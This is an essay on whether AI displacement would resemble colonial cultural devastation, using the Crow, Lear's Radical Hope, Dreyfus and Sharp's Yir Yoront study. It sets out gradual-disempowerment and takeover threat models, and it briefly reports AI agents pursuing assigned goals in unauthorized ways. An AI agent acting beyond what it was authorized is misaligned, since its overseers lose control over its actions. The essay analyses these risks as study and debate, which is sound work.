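# How displacement by AI would differ from colonial cultural destruction

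## What is being compared, and how a difference can matter

Colonial cultural destruction is the collapse of one people's way of life under another's rule. Peoples across the Americas, Africa and Australia went through it, usually along with killing, epidemics, the seizure of their land and their rulers' open contempt. Some writers now treat it as a precedent for artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that if AI systems take over most of what humans do, people may come to feel, even with enough to eat, that nothing they do matters any longer, as members of some colonized peoples did. The two cases differ, since an office can adopt AI without anyone losing land or life. Whether such differences weaken the forecast depends on which part of the colonial experience caused the despair.

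### The Crow after the buffalo

These writers return to the case of the Crow, or Apsáalooke, a people of the northern Great Plains whose reservation lies in southeastern Montana. In the middle of the nineteenth century the Crow lived by hunting buffalo (American bison) and moved with the herds, so they had to defend a shifting territory against the Sioux, the Cheyenne, the Blackfeet and other rivals. Hunting and war set their standards for a good life. A man won honor by "counting coups," which meant hitting an armed enemy with a stick, taking his weapons in the middle of a fight, or creeping into a camp at night to steal its horses. He could also plant his coup-stick in the ground before the enemy, and then had to hold that spot or die there. War also shaped the lives of people who did not fight. Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher who wrote about the Crow in The New York Review of Books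 in 2007, cites the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the tribe early in the twentieth century. Lowie found that girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, that women drew honor from their husbands' deeds, and that prayers were mostly about war.

The conditions for this life disappeared within a few decades. Smallpox in the 1840s cut the tribe from an estimated 10,000 people to about 2,000, according to the Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Crow Reservation Timeline* (2017). A treaty of 1851 recognized 38 million acres as Crow territory. Another treaty in 1868 left eight million, and by 1904 later cessions had reduced the reservation to its present 2.3 million. In 1883, fewer than 200 bison remained on the Plains, according to the Montana Historical Society.

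War between the tribes ended at about the same time. In 1889 five Yanktonai Sioux warriors set out to raid the Crow and came home three weeks later with nothing. The historian Anthony McGinnis, whose account appears in Daily Kos' *Indians 101 American Indians and Montana statehood in 1889* (2023), calls this the last recorded "formal" war party. The editors of the magazine The Point remark that on the reservation, stealing a neighboring tribe's horses became a matter for the local police.

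Federal agents ran the Montana reservations and controlled the food. According to the Montana Historical Society, they outlawed the Sun Dance, discouraged ceremonies in which families gave away their wealth, and could arrest people who broke the rules or stop their rations. In 1883 the government threatened to withhold rations from Crow parents who kept their children out of school.

Plenty Coups (1848–1932), the last great chief of the Crow, lived through all of this. Near the end of his life he told his story to Frank B. Linderman, a white writer, who published it in 1930. He would not talk about the years after the buffalo. When they went away, he told Linderman, "the hearts of my people fell to the ground," and "after this nothing happened."

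The remark is false as biography, since Plenty Coups went to Washington in 1885 with demands for his people and again in 1900 to press for just payment for a railroad's passage across the reservation. But others spoke this way too. *When the buffalo went away*, a 2026 essay by the blogger vishalblog, quotes the warrior Two Leggings on the reservation years ("We just lived") and the medicine woman Pretty Shield, who said that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. The wording of Plenty Coups's remark may not be exact, because it survives only in Linderman's English. *Hearing Native Voices*, the Montana Office of Public Instruction's teaching guide to other Crow and Sioux speeches, warns that white translators sometimes edited or summarized what speakers said.

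### What Lear made of the remark

Jonathan Lear (1948–2025), a philosopher and psychoanalyst at the University of Chicago, built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) on those four words. He asked what would have to be the case for the remark to be true, setting aside the obvious reading that an old man was describing depression. His answer is that the acts by which the Crow had measured their lives had become impossible in a stronger sense than being forbidden. A warrior who plants his coup-stick and runs away has failed. A man who plants one on a reservation, with no enemy who would treat it as a boundary, has not even failed. The act has lost its intelligibility, meaning that it can no longer count as the kind of act it was. When this happens to a whole way of life, so that people can no longer act on its ideas of a good life, Lear calls it cultural devastation.

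Lear's other conclusion gives the book its title. Plenty Coups, guided by a dream, led his people into farming and schooling without being able to say what a good Crow life would now look like. Lear calls this radical hope, a hope for some future good that those who hope do not yet have the concepts to understand. That hope was partly vindicated. In the University of Notre Dame's interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear recalls a ceremony in Chicago for the Crow curator Nina Sanders, who had fought for a year over how her museum exhibition would present her people. A tribal leader told her that she had counted coups that day. By Lear's reckoning, it took a hundred years for the old concept to be used in this new way.

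The book gives only limited support for a forecast. Lear told the same interviewer that he does not know what Plenty Coups meant and was not trying to find out. He asked what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was saying something true. This approach can show that a certain kind of loss is possible and what it would involve. It can't show how common the loss is, and it does not separate the effects of the end of hunting and war from those of the hunger, epidemics and humiliation that came with it.

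The other limit is that cultural devastation and despair are separate. Lear's example is Plenty Coups, who suffered cultural devastation but refused to despair. Evidence that despair usually follows has to come from elsewhere. Taylor says that closing down a culture ordinarily leads to widespread demoralization, alcohol and drug abuse, domestic violence, and children dropping out of school. So the precedent contains two claims, that a people's acts lost their meaning and that the people then despaired. A difference between the colonial case and AI could matter to either claim.

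### AI displacement and disempowerment

AI displacement, the other half of the comparison, has not happened. It is the scenario in which AI systems take over most work, decisions and cultural production while humans survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how this could come about, and its version requires neither a machine rebellion nor a sudden jump in ability. The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. Firms need workers, whose wages become the spending that firms compete for. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that harms too many of them risks losing its army. Ideas and songs need people to repeat them, which limits how much a successful idea can harm the people who hold it.

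Once AI systems can do these jobs better or more cheaply, firms and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that do not. This can happen without anyone intending it. Each replacement removes a reason for large institutions to give people what they want. Losses in one area also spread to the others, because companies with growing economic power can use it to shape opinion and law.

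Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from a harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans keep their wealth and may grow richer through capital ownership, government redistribution or a basic income, but their share of influence shrinks. Labor's share of national income falls toward zero, and more and more economic activity serves ends unrelated to what humans want. In the absolute case, humans struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by the usual statistics. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop producing what humans need because humans have too little money to make it profitable.

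The same distinction applies to culture. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have allowed more elaborate traditional art, digital media spread cultural knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger, so in some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever. But they are marginal within the states that surround them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position beside a much larger culture that AI systems make and spread. They add that this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself," but they worry that humans would be far less able to steer cultural change when it turned harmful.

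This use of the colonial precedent differs from the one that starts with Plenty Coups. It concerns where a culture may stand several generations after the collapse, and does not address despair or the generations in between, who, in Two Leggings's words, just lived. It is thin evidence, a one-paragraph illustration in a long paper, but a useful reminder that a culture with little influence can still produce good work.

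### Who draws the comparison, and for what

"On Radical Preservation," the editors' letter in Issue 37 of *The Point* (2026), applies Lear to AI. The editors fear that machine-written work could make concepts such as merit meaningless, much as life on the reservation made counting coups meaningless. They want readers to protect places where people read, write and argue without AI. They use the Crow to describe a danger that they think societies can still avoid by deciding which tasks must stay with human beings.

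vishalblog expects less from prevention. The essay applies Lear to a "slow takeoff," the term in AI debates for a passage to superhuman AI that takes years instead of days, so that people live through it. Its author is a self-described techno-optimist who expects a great many lives to improve, though "almost certainly not for us," since people who do not keep altering themselves will watch one familiar practice after another go the way of the buffalo. The claim here is about a generation. Those who grow up later may be fine.

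The heads of two leading AI companies have instead found reassurance in vanished ways of life, because people today do not find their own lives empty. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (Lederman, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supposes that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who allows that future jobs may look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer. But Amodei and Altman judge the change from the perspective of people who grew up after it, whereas Plenty Coups was a grown man when the buffalo disappeared. A transition can leave the great-grandchildren content and still ruin the lives of those who go through it. The Crow are also a less reassuring example than hunters in general, because their descendants did not simply step into comfortable modern lives.

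The philosopher Lederman shares the dread but has come to reject the strongest reason for it. He accepts that a world without necessary work would lose something of value, but denies that it would be worse on balance. His judgment is about how good such a world would be. The colonial precedent bears mainly on a separate question, whether the people in it would despair.

### The peaceful scenario is an assumption

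Nearly every difference between the two cases depends on AI displacement staying peaceful and leaving people well off, and nobody knows whether it would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, describes several possible futures. In one, humans stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose influence, while others end in extinction. To count as permanent, the loss must leave people no realistic way to regain influence, since people often hand over decisions while keeping the power to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues think the prosperous outcome could lead to extinction. They also warn that a state with automated police and soldiers could suppress protest without needing the consent of the people it would otherwise recruit.

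If events went that way, the differences would shrink. Humans whom richer AI-run firms had priced out of land and energy would be in a position similar to that of the Crow after 1868, though prices rather than treaties would have put them there. A government that no longer needed its citizens could also use force against them. Hunger and fear would then be enough to explain despair, without Lear's account. The Crow precedent is needed for the harder question of whether people would despair even if none of this happened.

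### How a disanalogy works

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that may weaken a conclusion carried from one to the other. Many differences don't affect the conclusion. For example, Plenty Coups lived in Montana and most office workers do not, but this has no bearing on whether office workers will despair. Six other differences are more likely to matter.

| Factor | The Crow | AI displacement that stays peaceful and prosperous |
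|---|---|---|
| Violence | The government could withhold food and arrest people, with an army behind it | Nobody uses force |
| Contempt | Officials set out to replace Crow customs with their own | Automating a task does not require despising those who did it |
| Dispossession | The Crow lost the buffalo and most of their land | People keep their property and may grow richer |
| Surviving outside culture | A larger human society surrounded the Crow and could teach, help or judge them | No human society remains outside |
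| Loss confined to one people | The Crow lost their way of life while their rulers kept theirs | Everyone loses together |
| Lack of consent | The government imposed the change within a generation | People adopt AI step by step, often by choice |

Suppose a people suffered factors A to F and then despaired, and AI displacement brings only D, E and F. The forecast that AI displacement will have the same result holds only if D, E and F are enough to cause despair by themselves. The Crow story alone cannot show whether they are, because the factors arrived within a few decades and overlapped.

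Whether a difference between the two cases matters depends on how the factor that differs caused harm. Violence, for example, may have hurt the Crow chiefly by ending hunting and war, which left their lives empty. If so, anything that ended a people's central practices would have the same effect, and the absence of soldiers would not be reassuring. Alternatively, the defeat itself may have done the damage, because the Crow knew that others had beaten them and could do as they liked. A peaceful transition would then lack the cause of the harm, and the forecast would lose most of its support. Lear's account fits the first explanation much better, but he based it on his interpretation of a remark that is compatible with both.

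A factor may also have been sufficient to cause despair without being necessary. If hunger and humiliation would each have caused it alone, removing only one would not prevent it. Some factors did both harm and good. The society that confined the Crow also offered them a military alliance, schools and, eventually, a museum in which to tell their own story. Without such a society, despair could be more likely, so a difference can either raise or lower the forecast of despair.

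To separate the factors, we can look for cases in which one was absent, or for comparisons that isolate one from the rest. A study of the Crow alone could not distinguish the effects of losing the bison from those of colonial rule in general. In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, the economists Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022) therefore compared Native nations that had relied on the bison with others that the United States also colonized. People in the bison nations had been among the tallest in the world, but this advantage vanished among the generations who grew up without the herds. In the early 1900s the share of children who died was 16 percentage points greater in these nations than in the others, and since the later twentieth century their average income per head has been 28 percent below that of the others. Differences in farming conditions, self-government or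 the application of the Dawes Act, the 1887 law that divided reservations into private plots, do not account for the gap.

That is strong evidence that losing the bison did harm beyond that of colonial rule, but weaker evidence about despair. Height, mortality and income do not measure meaning, although an earlier abstract of the same study associated the regional disparities with suicide and unrest. The bison were also food, trade goods and the center of a way of life, so a comparison that isolates their loss from conquest still cannot separate the effects of hunger from the effects of no longer having anything worth doing.

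## How a way of life loses its meaning, and whether machines could cause it

Lear explains how the Crow came to have nothing worth doing by starting from the purposes that a people share and asking what happens to ordinary acts once nobody can pursue those purposes. Hunger plays no part in this explanation, so the same thing could happen to a safe and well-fed society if machines took away enough of its people's purposes.

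### From shared ends to empty acts

Among the Crow, war and hunting gave a purpose to activities that an outsider might take for play. According to vishalblog, when Plenty Coups was a boy, his grandfather sent him out to catch a yellow butterfly. He caught one after hours of running, and his grandfather told him to rub its wings over his heart and ask for its grace and swiftness. Soon every Crow boy was chasing butterflies. Adults did not have to beat boys into practicing, because speed would one day help them steal horses and win coups. Riding, swimming, scouting and making arrows served the same purpose.

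Coups also protected the boundary of the Crow's shifting hunting grounds. Lear, whom Charles Taylor quotes in The New York Review of Books, treats a coup as the minimum a warrior had to do to make an enemy recognize that boundary. A planted stick worked only because a Sioux warrior knew what it meant and wanted the game beyond it. Once the buffalo were gone and the tribes had stopped fighting, the Crow no longer had a herd to defend against rivals.

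Lear explains the result with a story about a restaurant. A woman asks for her usual buffalo burger, and the waiter tells her that she ate the last buffalo a week ago. She can't have the burger, but she has still ordered one, and she could order something else. If restaurants disappeared because people stopped arranging meals that way, she could say the same words to a stranger, but nothing she said or did would count as ordering. Taylor calls this a radical impossibility, unlike the ordinary impossibility of getting a burger when there is no buffalo. On the reservation, a man who wanted to count coups was like someone trying to order a meal after restaurants had disappeared.

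A young Crow might still creep out at night and take a horse. Lear thinks such a man is confused, because he makes the same movements as his grandfather without noticing that they are no longer the same act and now express nostalgia. *Crow life* (2011), a philosophy blog post, quotes this passage but argues that a man who planted his coup-stick in battle really did plant it, even if the only surviving witnesses had no idea what a coup-stick was, and that a historian who learns about the custom can describe him correctly. So the Crow lost the ability to continue these practices, but what they had already done kept its meaning.

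Parents feel this in a particular way because they have to tell children what to become. Taylor asks what it means to be a father if you can't hand on the skills of a warrior. Words for virtues also lost their meaning, and nobody could say any longer what a brave man did. Pretty Shield told Linderman that the Crow never used to strike their children. But when a granddaughter ran off to a dance with a bad young man after Pretty Shield had forbidden it, she fetched the girl home and whipped her with a saddle-strap. She was ashamed of it, and she told this story just before remarking that she was living a life she did not understand.

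In vishalblog's interpretation, Pretty Shield could no longer persuade the girl because they were no longer aiming at the same kind of life, so she had only the strap left. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Grandmothers in many stable societies have quarreled with girls about dances, and the government had been pushing Crow children into its schools since the 1880s. Pretty Shield also spoke to Linderman through an interpreter and in sign language, according to the National Park Service's *Pretty shield Medicine Woman of the Crows*, so her wording calls for the same caution as Plenty Coups's.

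### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who worked mainly on Martin Heidegger, admired the book but thought that Lear had conflated two kinds of loss. Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, distinguishes a way of life that people can no longer live from one that they can no longer imagine wanting. Someone who loses the person he loves finds the old life impossible but still longs for it, whereas someone who has fallen out of love can't see what the attraction was and would be embarrassed to have the other person back. Dreyfus calls only the second kind of loss unintelligible. He names it "cultural collapse" and uses Lear's phrase, "cultural devastation", for mere impossibility, which is a milder loss than Lear had in mind.

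By this standard both halves of the restaurant story describe impossibility, since a person can miss restaurants just as she can miss buffalo. Dreyfus says that for the order to become unintelligible, she would have to go from building her life around buffalo burgers to being a crusading vegetarian who finds it inconceivable that anyone would eat one. He also asks whether Plenty Coups, who buried his coup-stick in the grave of the Unknown Soldier, meant that a life of heroic fighting was no longer possible, or whether the old chief could no longer see why men would fight over territory and scalp each other.

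The answer affects what we should expect next. According to Dreyfus, people who find their old life impossible are prone to nostalgia, while people who can no longer make sense of it at all are in danger of fanaticism and nihilism. Taggart (2015) summarizes and endorses this view in *Cultural devastation vs. cultural collapse*.

In the same issue of the journal, Sherman (2009) raised a related difficulty in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*. She asked what the "annihilation" of a culture amounts to, and what it would mean for a nation to go on, or to stop, when the marks of going on have disappeared. She also observed that Lear tells the story from the inside, as the Crow's own question about how to live, and leaves aside what one party owed another. His account can therefore be applied where nobody has done wrong, but he says little about how much the wrong itself hurt the Crow.

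Lear (2009), in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, answered that the breakdown lies in practical intelligibility, which philosophers overlook because they tend to frame the problem in terms of theoretical reason. A year earlier, according to the notes in *Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008), he had explained the distinction to a Heidegger reading group using the example of marriage. A woman may find that it no longer makes sense to her that she is married to this man, or that marriage itself no longer makes sense to her. Both are facts about her state of mind. But suppose that the rulers of a future city abolish all intimacy and sexual reproduction, as in an extreme version of Plato's republic. She may remember what marriage was and be able to explain it to a child, but neither she nor anyone else can live as a married person or use the concept to decide what to do next.

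Lear seems to be right about the Crow. Plenty Coups still loved the life of his youth, and he told Linderman that he could remember much more about war and horse stealing and would gladly tell it. In Dreyfus's stricter sense, a way of life is unintelligible only when its own survivors find it baffling, and the Crow, the subject of Lear's book, would not qualify. That sense fits converts better, and perhaps great-grandchildren, who may wonder why anyone cared about hitting an enemy with a stick.

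Lear's reply also explains why cultural devastation and despair can occur separately. If the breakdown happens to a concept rather than to anyone's mind, then neither widespread misery about AI nor widespread contentment would prove whether human practices had lost their sense.

### Merit as a modern version of counting coups

Taylor doubts that people in modern societies could easily lose as much as the Crow did. He imagines hackers making computers too dangerous to use, strikes closing down professional soccer, or classical music losing all its funding. A gifted computer designer, a champion player or a virtuoso violinist would suffer a hard blow, but each could still be a spouse, earn money, or be active in a church or a political movement, and could "pick up and start again." A Crow warrior had no other career to turn to. Modern societies even admire people who reinvent themselves.

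Taylor wrote this in 2007 about people who lose one occupation while others remain. AI displacement would eliminate many occupations at about the same time, and a person who reinvents herself by changing careers needs another career to move into. His defense still applies to marriage, friendship and church, but it is much weaker for people whose idea of a good life is a succession of jobs done well.

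The Point's editors go further and propose merit as a concept that most occupations share. They admit that modern societies are far less coherent than the old Crow world, and that people argue constantly about who deserves what. But people who argue about whether their country is a meritocracy agree that people can deserve credit. The editors regard merit as the way a society of free people judges what its members do with their freedom, much as the Crow used coups to decide whom to honor.

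Credit depends on knowing who did the work. Companies now advertise how easily users can pass off an AI tool's work as their own. The editors expect that children who grow up with machines offering to complete every task will come to see doing a task themselves as a hobbyist's preference, like using a typewriter. It would then be hypocritical for parents to hold their children to the standards of effort that shaped the parents themselves, and the editors quote Pretty Shield on this point. They make the same argument about authenticity, expertise and deliberation. They ask how anyone will explain why a man should write his own love letters if all that matters about a piece of writing is whether it "works."

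Today's complaints about cheating do not show that this has happened. A student who hands in a machine's essay is like the warrior who plants his stick and runs away, because each has failed a standard that still applies to him. The editors know this, and they fear a later time when nobody would call handing in such an essay cheating.

The editors' typewriter comparison, however, supports a weaker claim than they need. A man who types his letters on an old machine is still writing letters, and everyone understands what he is doing. Work done by hand could likewise lose its pay and prestige and still make sense to people, like ordering buffalo at a restaurant that has run out. For merit to become like ordering in a world without restaurants, people would have to stop caring who did a piece of work, or lose any way of finding out. The editors give reasons to fear both, but their evidence is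 mostly changes in vocabulary, such as the spread of "slop" as a word for bad machine-made culture. They also think the comparison with the Crow is misleading in one way, because some AI enthusiasts would give up human faculties themselves, not just one people's customs.

### Chess and Go after the machines

Board games offer a better test, because machines have been better than people at them for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Lederman remarks that chess has never been more popular. He adds that the ancient Greeks held footraces long after they had domesticated the horse. A chess title still means what it did, because it has always ranked people against one another and spectators can see who is playing. So a standard can survive a machine that does the work better when people can see who did the work and care about it, but readers can't tell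 who wrote an essay from the text alone.

In Lear's terms, Go still made sense after a machine beat the champion Lee Sedol, though his case is the obvious evidence on the other side. Lee lost a match to Google's program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. He said the defeat, "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing," because even as the number one player he would face an opponent that nobody could beat. He could still have entered tournaments and won them, and everyone would have understood what he had won. But he had lost his own reason for playing, which was to be the best there was. A professional who only wanted to beat other people could have watched the same match and kept their reason to play.

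Both pieces of evidence are thin. Lee was one elite player, and his retirement doesn't show how ordinary professionals felt. The popularity of chess reflects amateurs and spectators far more than the people who earn a living from it. Jason Polak, a reader who commented under Lederman's essay, says computers have damaged the world championship by turning it into a contest of technical preparation. He says this is why players have taken up Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position.

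Polak also objects to generalizing from sport to everything else. People watch the high jump to see a human being jump, he says, but they want a work of art for what it is, whoever made it. Lederman replied that we value such things this way now but might learn to value them differently. Polak's view better describes the present, though Lederman may turn out to be right if tastes change.

Mathematics is somewhere between a sport and a useful product, so it is a good place to look for such a change. Lederman cites two winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honor. Terence Tao imagines machines proving thousands of theorems at once. Akshay Venkatesh has written that mechanizing thought will alter our understanding of what mathematics is, and Lederman reads him as suggesting that mathematicians might come to value human understanding more than getting the answer. Both forecasts come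 from people with exceptionally secure careers, and we can't tell from them how working mathematicians will feel when a machine proves their theorem before they do.

Another commenter, Alex Fischer, whose field is physics for quantum computing, says that if AI made him obsolete as an explorer of ideas, physics would become his hobby and exploring deep caves, now his hobby, would become his life's work. He would start again, as Taylor expects, but he adds that this would last only until robots improved as much as language models have.

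These cases differ in what each activity needs from the rest of the world in order to have a point.

| What the activity needs | Examples | What happens when machines do it better |
|---|---|---|
| That no one, human or machine, got there first or does it better | Making a discovery; Lee's ambition in Go | People can no longer do it |
| That other people need the result | Nursing, engineering, finding a cure | It loses its point once machines meet the need and people accept their help |
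| That other people know and care who did it | Chess titles, exams, love letters | It survives as long as authorship stays visible and people still care |
| Only that someone does it | Climbing, learning a piece on the piano, understanding a proof | Nothing changes |

The Point's argument about merit concerns activities that depend on visible authorship, and chess is evidence that such activities can survive. It is not evidence about nursing, because nobody needs a chess move the way a patient needs a nurse.

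### Being first and being needed

Lederman's essay is mainly about discovery and service, the two kinds of meaning that superior machines threaten most directly. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. Discoveries are scarce, since nobody can be the first to see a territory someone else has already seen. If machines make all the remaining ones, a life devoted to discovery will no longer be possible. Lederman at first saw this as a reason for dread, but then decided that being first has no value in itself.

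Lederman argues from a thought experiment about Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we would not think any less of Fleming's life, because he still relieved an enormous amount of suffering. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a problem.

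The example shows that we don't admire Fleming for being first. But the alien kept its penicillin to itself, so people on Earth still needed Fleming's. An AI system that finds a drug first will presumably share it, and a chemist who rediscovers it a year later will not have cured anyone by doing so. She would still have the joy and the understanding, like a student who works through an old proof, but not the usefulness to others that made Fleming's life so admirable. Lederman's argument therefore places most of the value of discovery in being useful to other people, and that value could be lost if AI systems make the discoveries first.

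Lederman counts service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, as good in itself. Pessimists say nothing could make up for losing it. Lederman mentions the young Karl Marx, who thought people become fully human by producing what others need. Lederman answers that pessimists forget how bad most work is. His example is Luo Huazhang, a Chinese former factory worker who could not find a job that left him time for himself. Luo quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and took up reading philosophy. In 2021 he wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that went viral among overworked young people. Lederman also thinks there is something narcissistic about regretting the end of other people's diseases because you lose the chance to be a hero. He expects love, friendship and new art to more than make up for the loss of service.

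But Luo's story is a poor guide to how people would feel in such a world, because he left a job he hated in a society that still needed workers, and people admired him for it. If nobody had a job to leave, lying flat would no longer be a protest and might not feel like a choice.

Lederman's account of what people would do instead draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued in the 1970s that voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which he called games, could give people a purpose. Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects," since these would include running a marathon or skiing to the South Pole. He adds the work of shaping one's own character, which no machine can do for a person. Polak doubts that most people can live on projects of this kind. Lederman replied that professors like himself are worse at it than others because they love their jobs so much. A third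 commenter, Hyman Rosen, wrote that he had been retired for over four years, spent his time on films, video games and books, did not look for meaning, and was happy. Experiments that compare paid work with cash are a better guide than these blog comments, which can't settle the question.

Amodei's point about hunter-gatherers shows that people can find new purposes after losing old ones, which is evidence against the view that meaning depends on one particular practice. But the hunters' descendants went on to farm, build, nurse and teach, all of which other people needed. Every earlier change of this sort replaced one kind of necessary work with another, so there is no precedent for most adults having nothing to do that anyone else needs. Altman predicts that people will find the "fake" jobs of the future satisfying, which assumes that this replacement will continue or that it will be enough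 for people to believe it has.

Child-rearing may be the hardest case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Deep Utopia* Lederman discusses, suggests that a robot might one day teach and comfort a child better than its parents could, and never lose patience, so that it would be selfish of parents to insist on doing the job. Pretty Shield could not tell her granddaughter what to become, whereas children in Bostrom's scenario would not need their parents as teachers at all. Lederman thinks that much everyday care isn't like curing a disease, and that the good of doing small things for each other could outweigh doing them badly. If he is right, family life would keep its point even when machines are better at it, and the Crow pattern would not extend to the part of life where Pretty Shield felt it most.

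Lederman found the nearest parallel to his own dread in his in-laws' village of Sellero, in the Italian Alps. The local dialects had separate words for chestnuts that people boiled, dried or made into porridge, and a name for every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up too fast to use the names, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The villagers grieve for this dying set of concepts, but they think they are better off, and none of them wants to go back fifty years, when meals were less certain. Their loss is something like the breakdown Lear describes, without the despair, although they had it easier than the Crow because most parts of their lives did not depend on chestnuts.

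Whether losing an activity takes the meaning out of a way of life may depend on how much of that life was organized around it. War had organized nearly all of Crow life, so very little of that life survived when war ended. Lederman thinks work has a similar place in the lives of professional Americans, who understand their place in the world through degrees and jobs, as other people do through particular mountains and trees. If so, AI could take away much of the meaning in their lives, as the reservation did for Crow warriors, but without force or poverty. A lawyer who has built her life around her cases has more to fear than someone in Sellero, who could still pick mushrooms in the summer.

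## Loss without violence

The villagers of Sellero lost their vocabulary for chestnuts in peacetime. Most colonized peoples lost far more while their relatives were also dying, and those deaths may have caused much of their despair.

### What the violence did

Epidemics, killing, forced removal and the taking of children each did harm that has nothing to do with Lear's argument. After the smallpox, nearly every surviving Crow must have lost close relatives. In the 1830s the United States forced the Cherokee and other southeastern nations to move west of the Mississippi, and thousands died in camps or on the way. Governments in the United States, Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their parents and put them in institutions that often punished them for speaking their own languages. Many of these children later had to raise their own children without having grown up in a family.

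Grief, fear and broken families lead to the same troubles that Charles Taylor attributes to the closing down of a culture. A man who has seen most of his family die may drink whether or not his people's idea of a good life still makes sense. Researchers who study intergenerational trauma think such harm can reach grandchildren who never saw the events, so it may also cause despair in people born much later.

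The order of events among the Crow is some evidence that the end of hunting and war, rather than mass death, took the meaning out of Crow life. Plenty Coups grew up among the survivors of smallpox, which had killed most of the Crow, but he still trained to be a raider and loved that life, so the Crow had kept their way of life. They had also allied themselves with the United States and so avoided the wars that the Sioux fought against it. Plenty Coups dated his people's loss of heart to the disappearance of the buffalo. However, this is one old man's dating, and hunger arrived along with the reservation.

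Violence and the loss of meaning overlap, because colonizers often ended practices by force. A school that keeps a girl from her grandmother for years hurts them both and stops the grandmother from teaching her. Peaceful AI displacement would not hurt them in this way, but it could still end the teaching if children came to learn everything from machines.

### Land, disease and machines without goals

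Some people think the colonial comparison fails even without considering despair. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has compared a conflict between AI and humanity to "guns against sticks." Niko_Movich, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the analogy is right about the difference in power but wrong about the source of the danger. Colonizers conquered because they were competing for scarce resources and territory, and the worst harm to Indigenous peoples came from disease, which neither side understood. On this view, AI does not compete with people for land or food, produces nothing without a prompt, and has no goals except those people give it.

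The argument is aimed at predictions of conquest and is weaker against the forecast of despair. Even if disease caused most of the deaths, it may not have caused most of the damage to ways of life, as the Crow case suggests. Disease also killed people without anyone intending it, so a lack of hostile intentions would not make AI harmless. Niko_Movich accepts this and prefers to compare AI to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people bred by using a powerful tool carelessly.

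The premise that AI has no goals is the weakest part of the argument. It fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than the AI agents that companies run in 2026. An agent takes a single instruction and then plans, uses software and checks its own results over many steps, often for hours. It chooses the intermediate aims itself, and developers have caught agents pursuing assigned results in ways that nobody had authorized. This objection does not depend on whether an agent wants things as a person does. Even a tool without goals can serve the goals of the people who use it, as rifles served colonial armies. If a firm tells its agents to increase profits, they have a use for cheap land and electricity, and they may outbid people for both, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

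The argument shows that peaceful displacement would differ from conquest, but the forecast already assumes this difference. Peoples who went through rapid change without much violence are a better test of the forecast.

### Steel axes on Cape York

The best-known example comes from the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of western Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp spent 29 months in the area between 1933 and 1935, among groups who still held their own land. His 1952 paper *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* argues that a useful tool could bring down a culture without anyone intending it.

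In Sharp's account, Yir Yoront men owned the stone axes. Women constantly needed axes for tasks such as cutting firewood and had to borrow them from a husband or another male relative, so every loan confirmed who deferred to whom. Men got the stone for the axe heads from trading partners to the south. Then the missions began to hand out steel axes, including to women and young men. An older man who kept away from the missionaries might now have to ask a junior for an axe, and men had less reason to keep up their trading partnerships.

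Sharp thought the damage to belief would be worse. Each clan had its totems, which were things, activities or states that myths connected with the clan and its land. One clan of about 40 people had more than 220, including axes, ashes, stars, sores and shame. Sharp concluded that the system covered nearly everything in the world, so it had no room for the new goods. He wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system." He predicted that people would abandon their totemic beliefs altogether and fall into anxiety, sorcery or apathy, and that missionaries could then help them build a new set of beliefs.

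John Taylor, an Australian anthropologist who had read the paper as a student, went to see whether this had happened. He worked at the Edward River settlement from 1968 and returned in 1988. In *Goods and Gods*, he reports that the people looked like devout Christians in church records, with about 270 baptisms by 1967. But children and adults could still name their main totems without hesitation, and in the bush they behaved as if spirits were around them. Women still had to borrow axes from the men, who owned them.

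People had made room for the newcomers by adding to their myths. In one new story, God offers the ancestors guns, books and pencils. They find the letters too hard and give everything back, and God tells them to make spears and hunt. An older myth about a burning hut gained a few sentences explaining the different races by how badly each group's ancestors were burned. People also didn't need a myth for every object. When John Taylor asked who had the story for the wild pig, a man said there must be one somewhere and that it probably belonged to a white man.

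Ritual changed in the same way. People customarily abandoned a hut after a death, but they could not abandon the prefabricated houses that the government began to supply. So they invented the "house opening," a ceremony that made a dead person's house fit to live in again. It included dances based on those of the Torres Strait Islanders and others from the large initiation ceremonies, which were last held in 1946.

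People also stopped performing the rites meant to keep up the supply of game and edible plants, because most of their food now came from the store. Of the details in this case, this one is closest to AI displacement, because abundance, rather than a ban, removed the reason for a practice. John Taylor does not describe anyone mourning these rites. People kept hunting and fishing, and now thought of the bush as a place of plenty.

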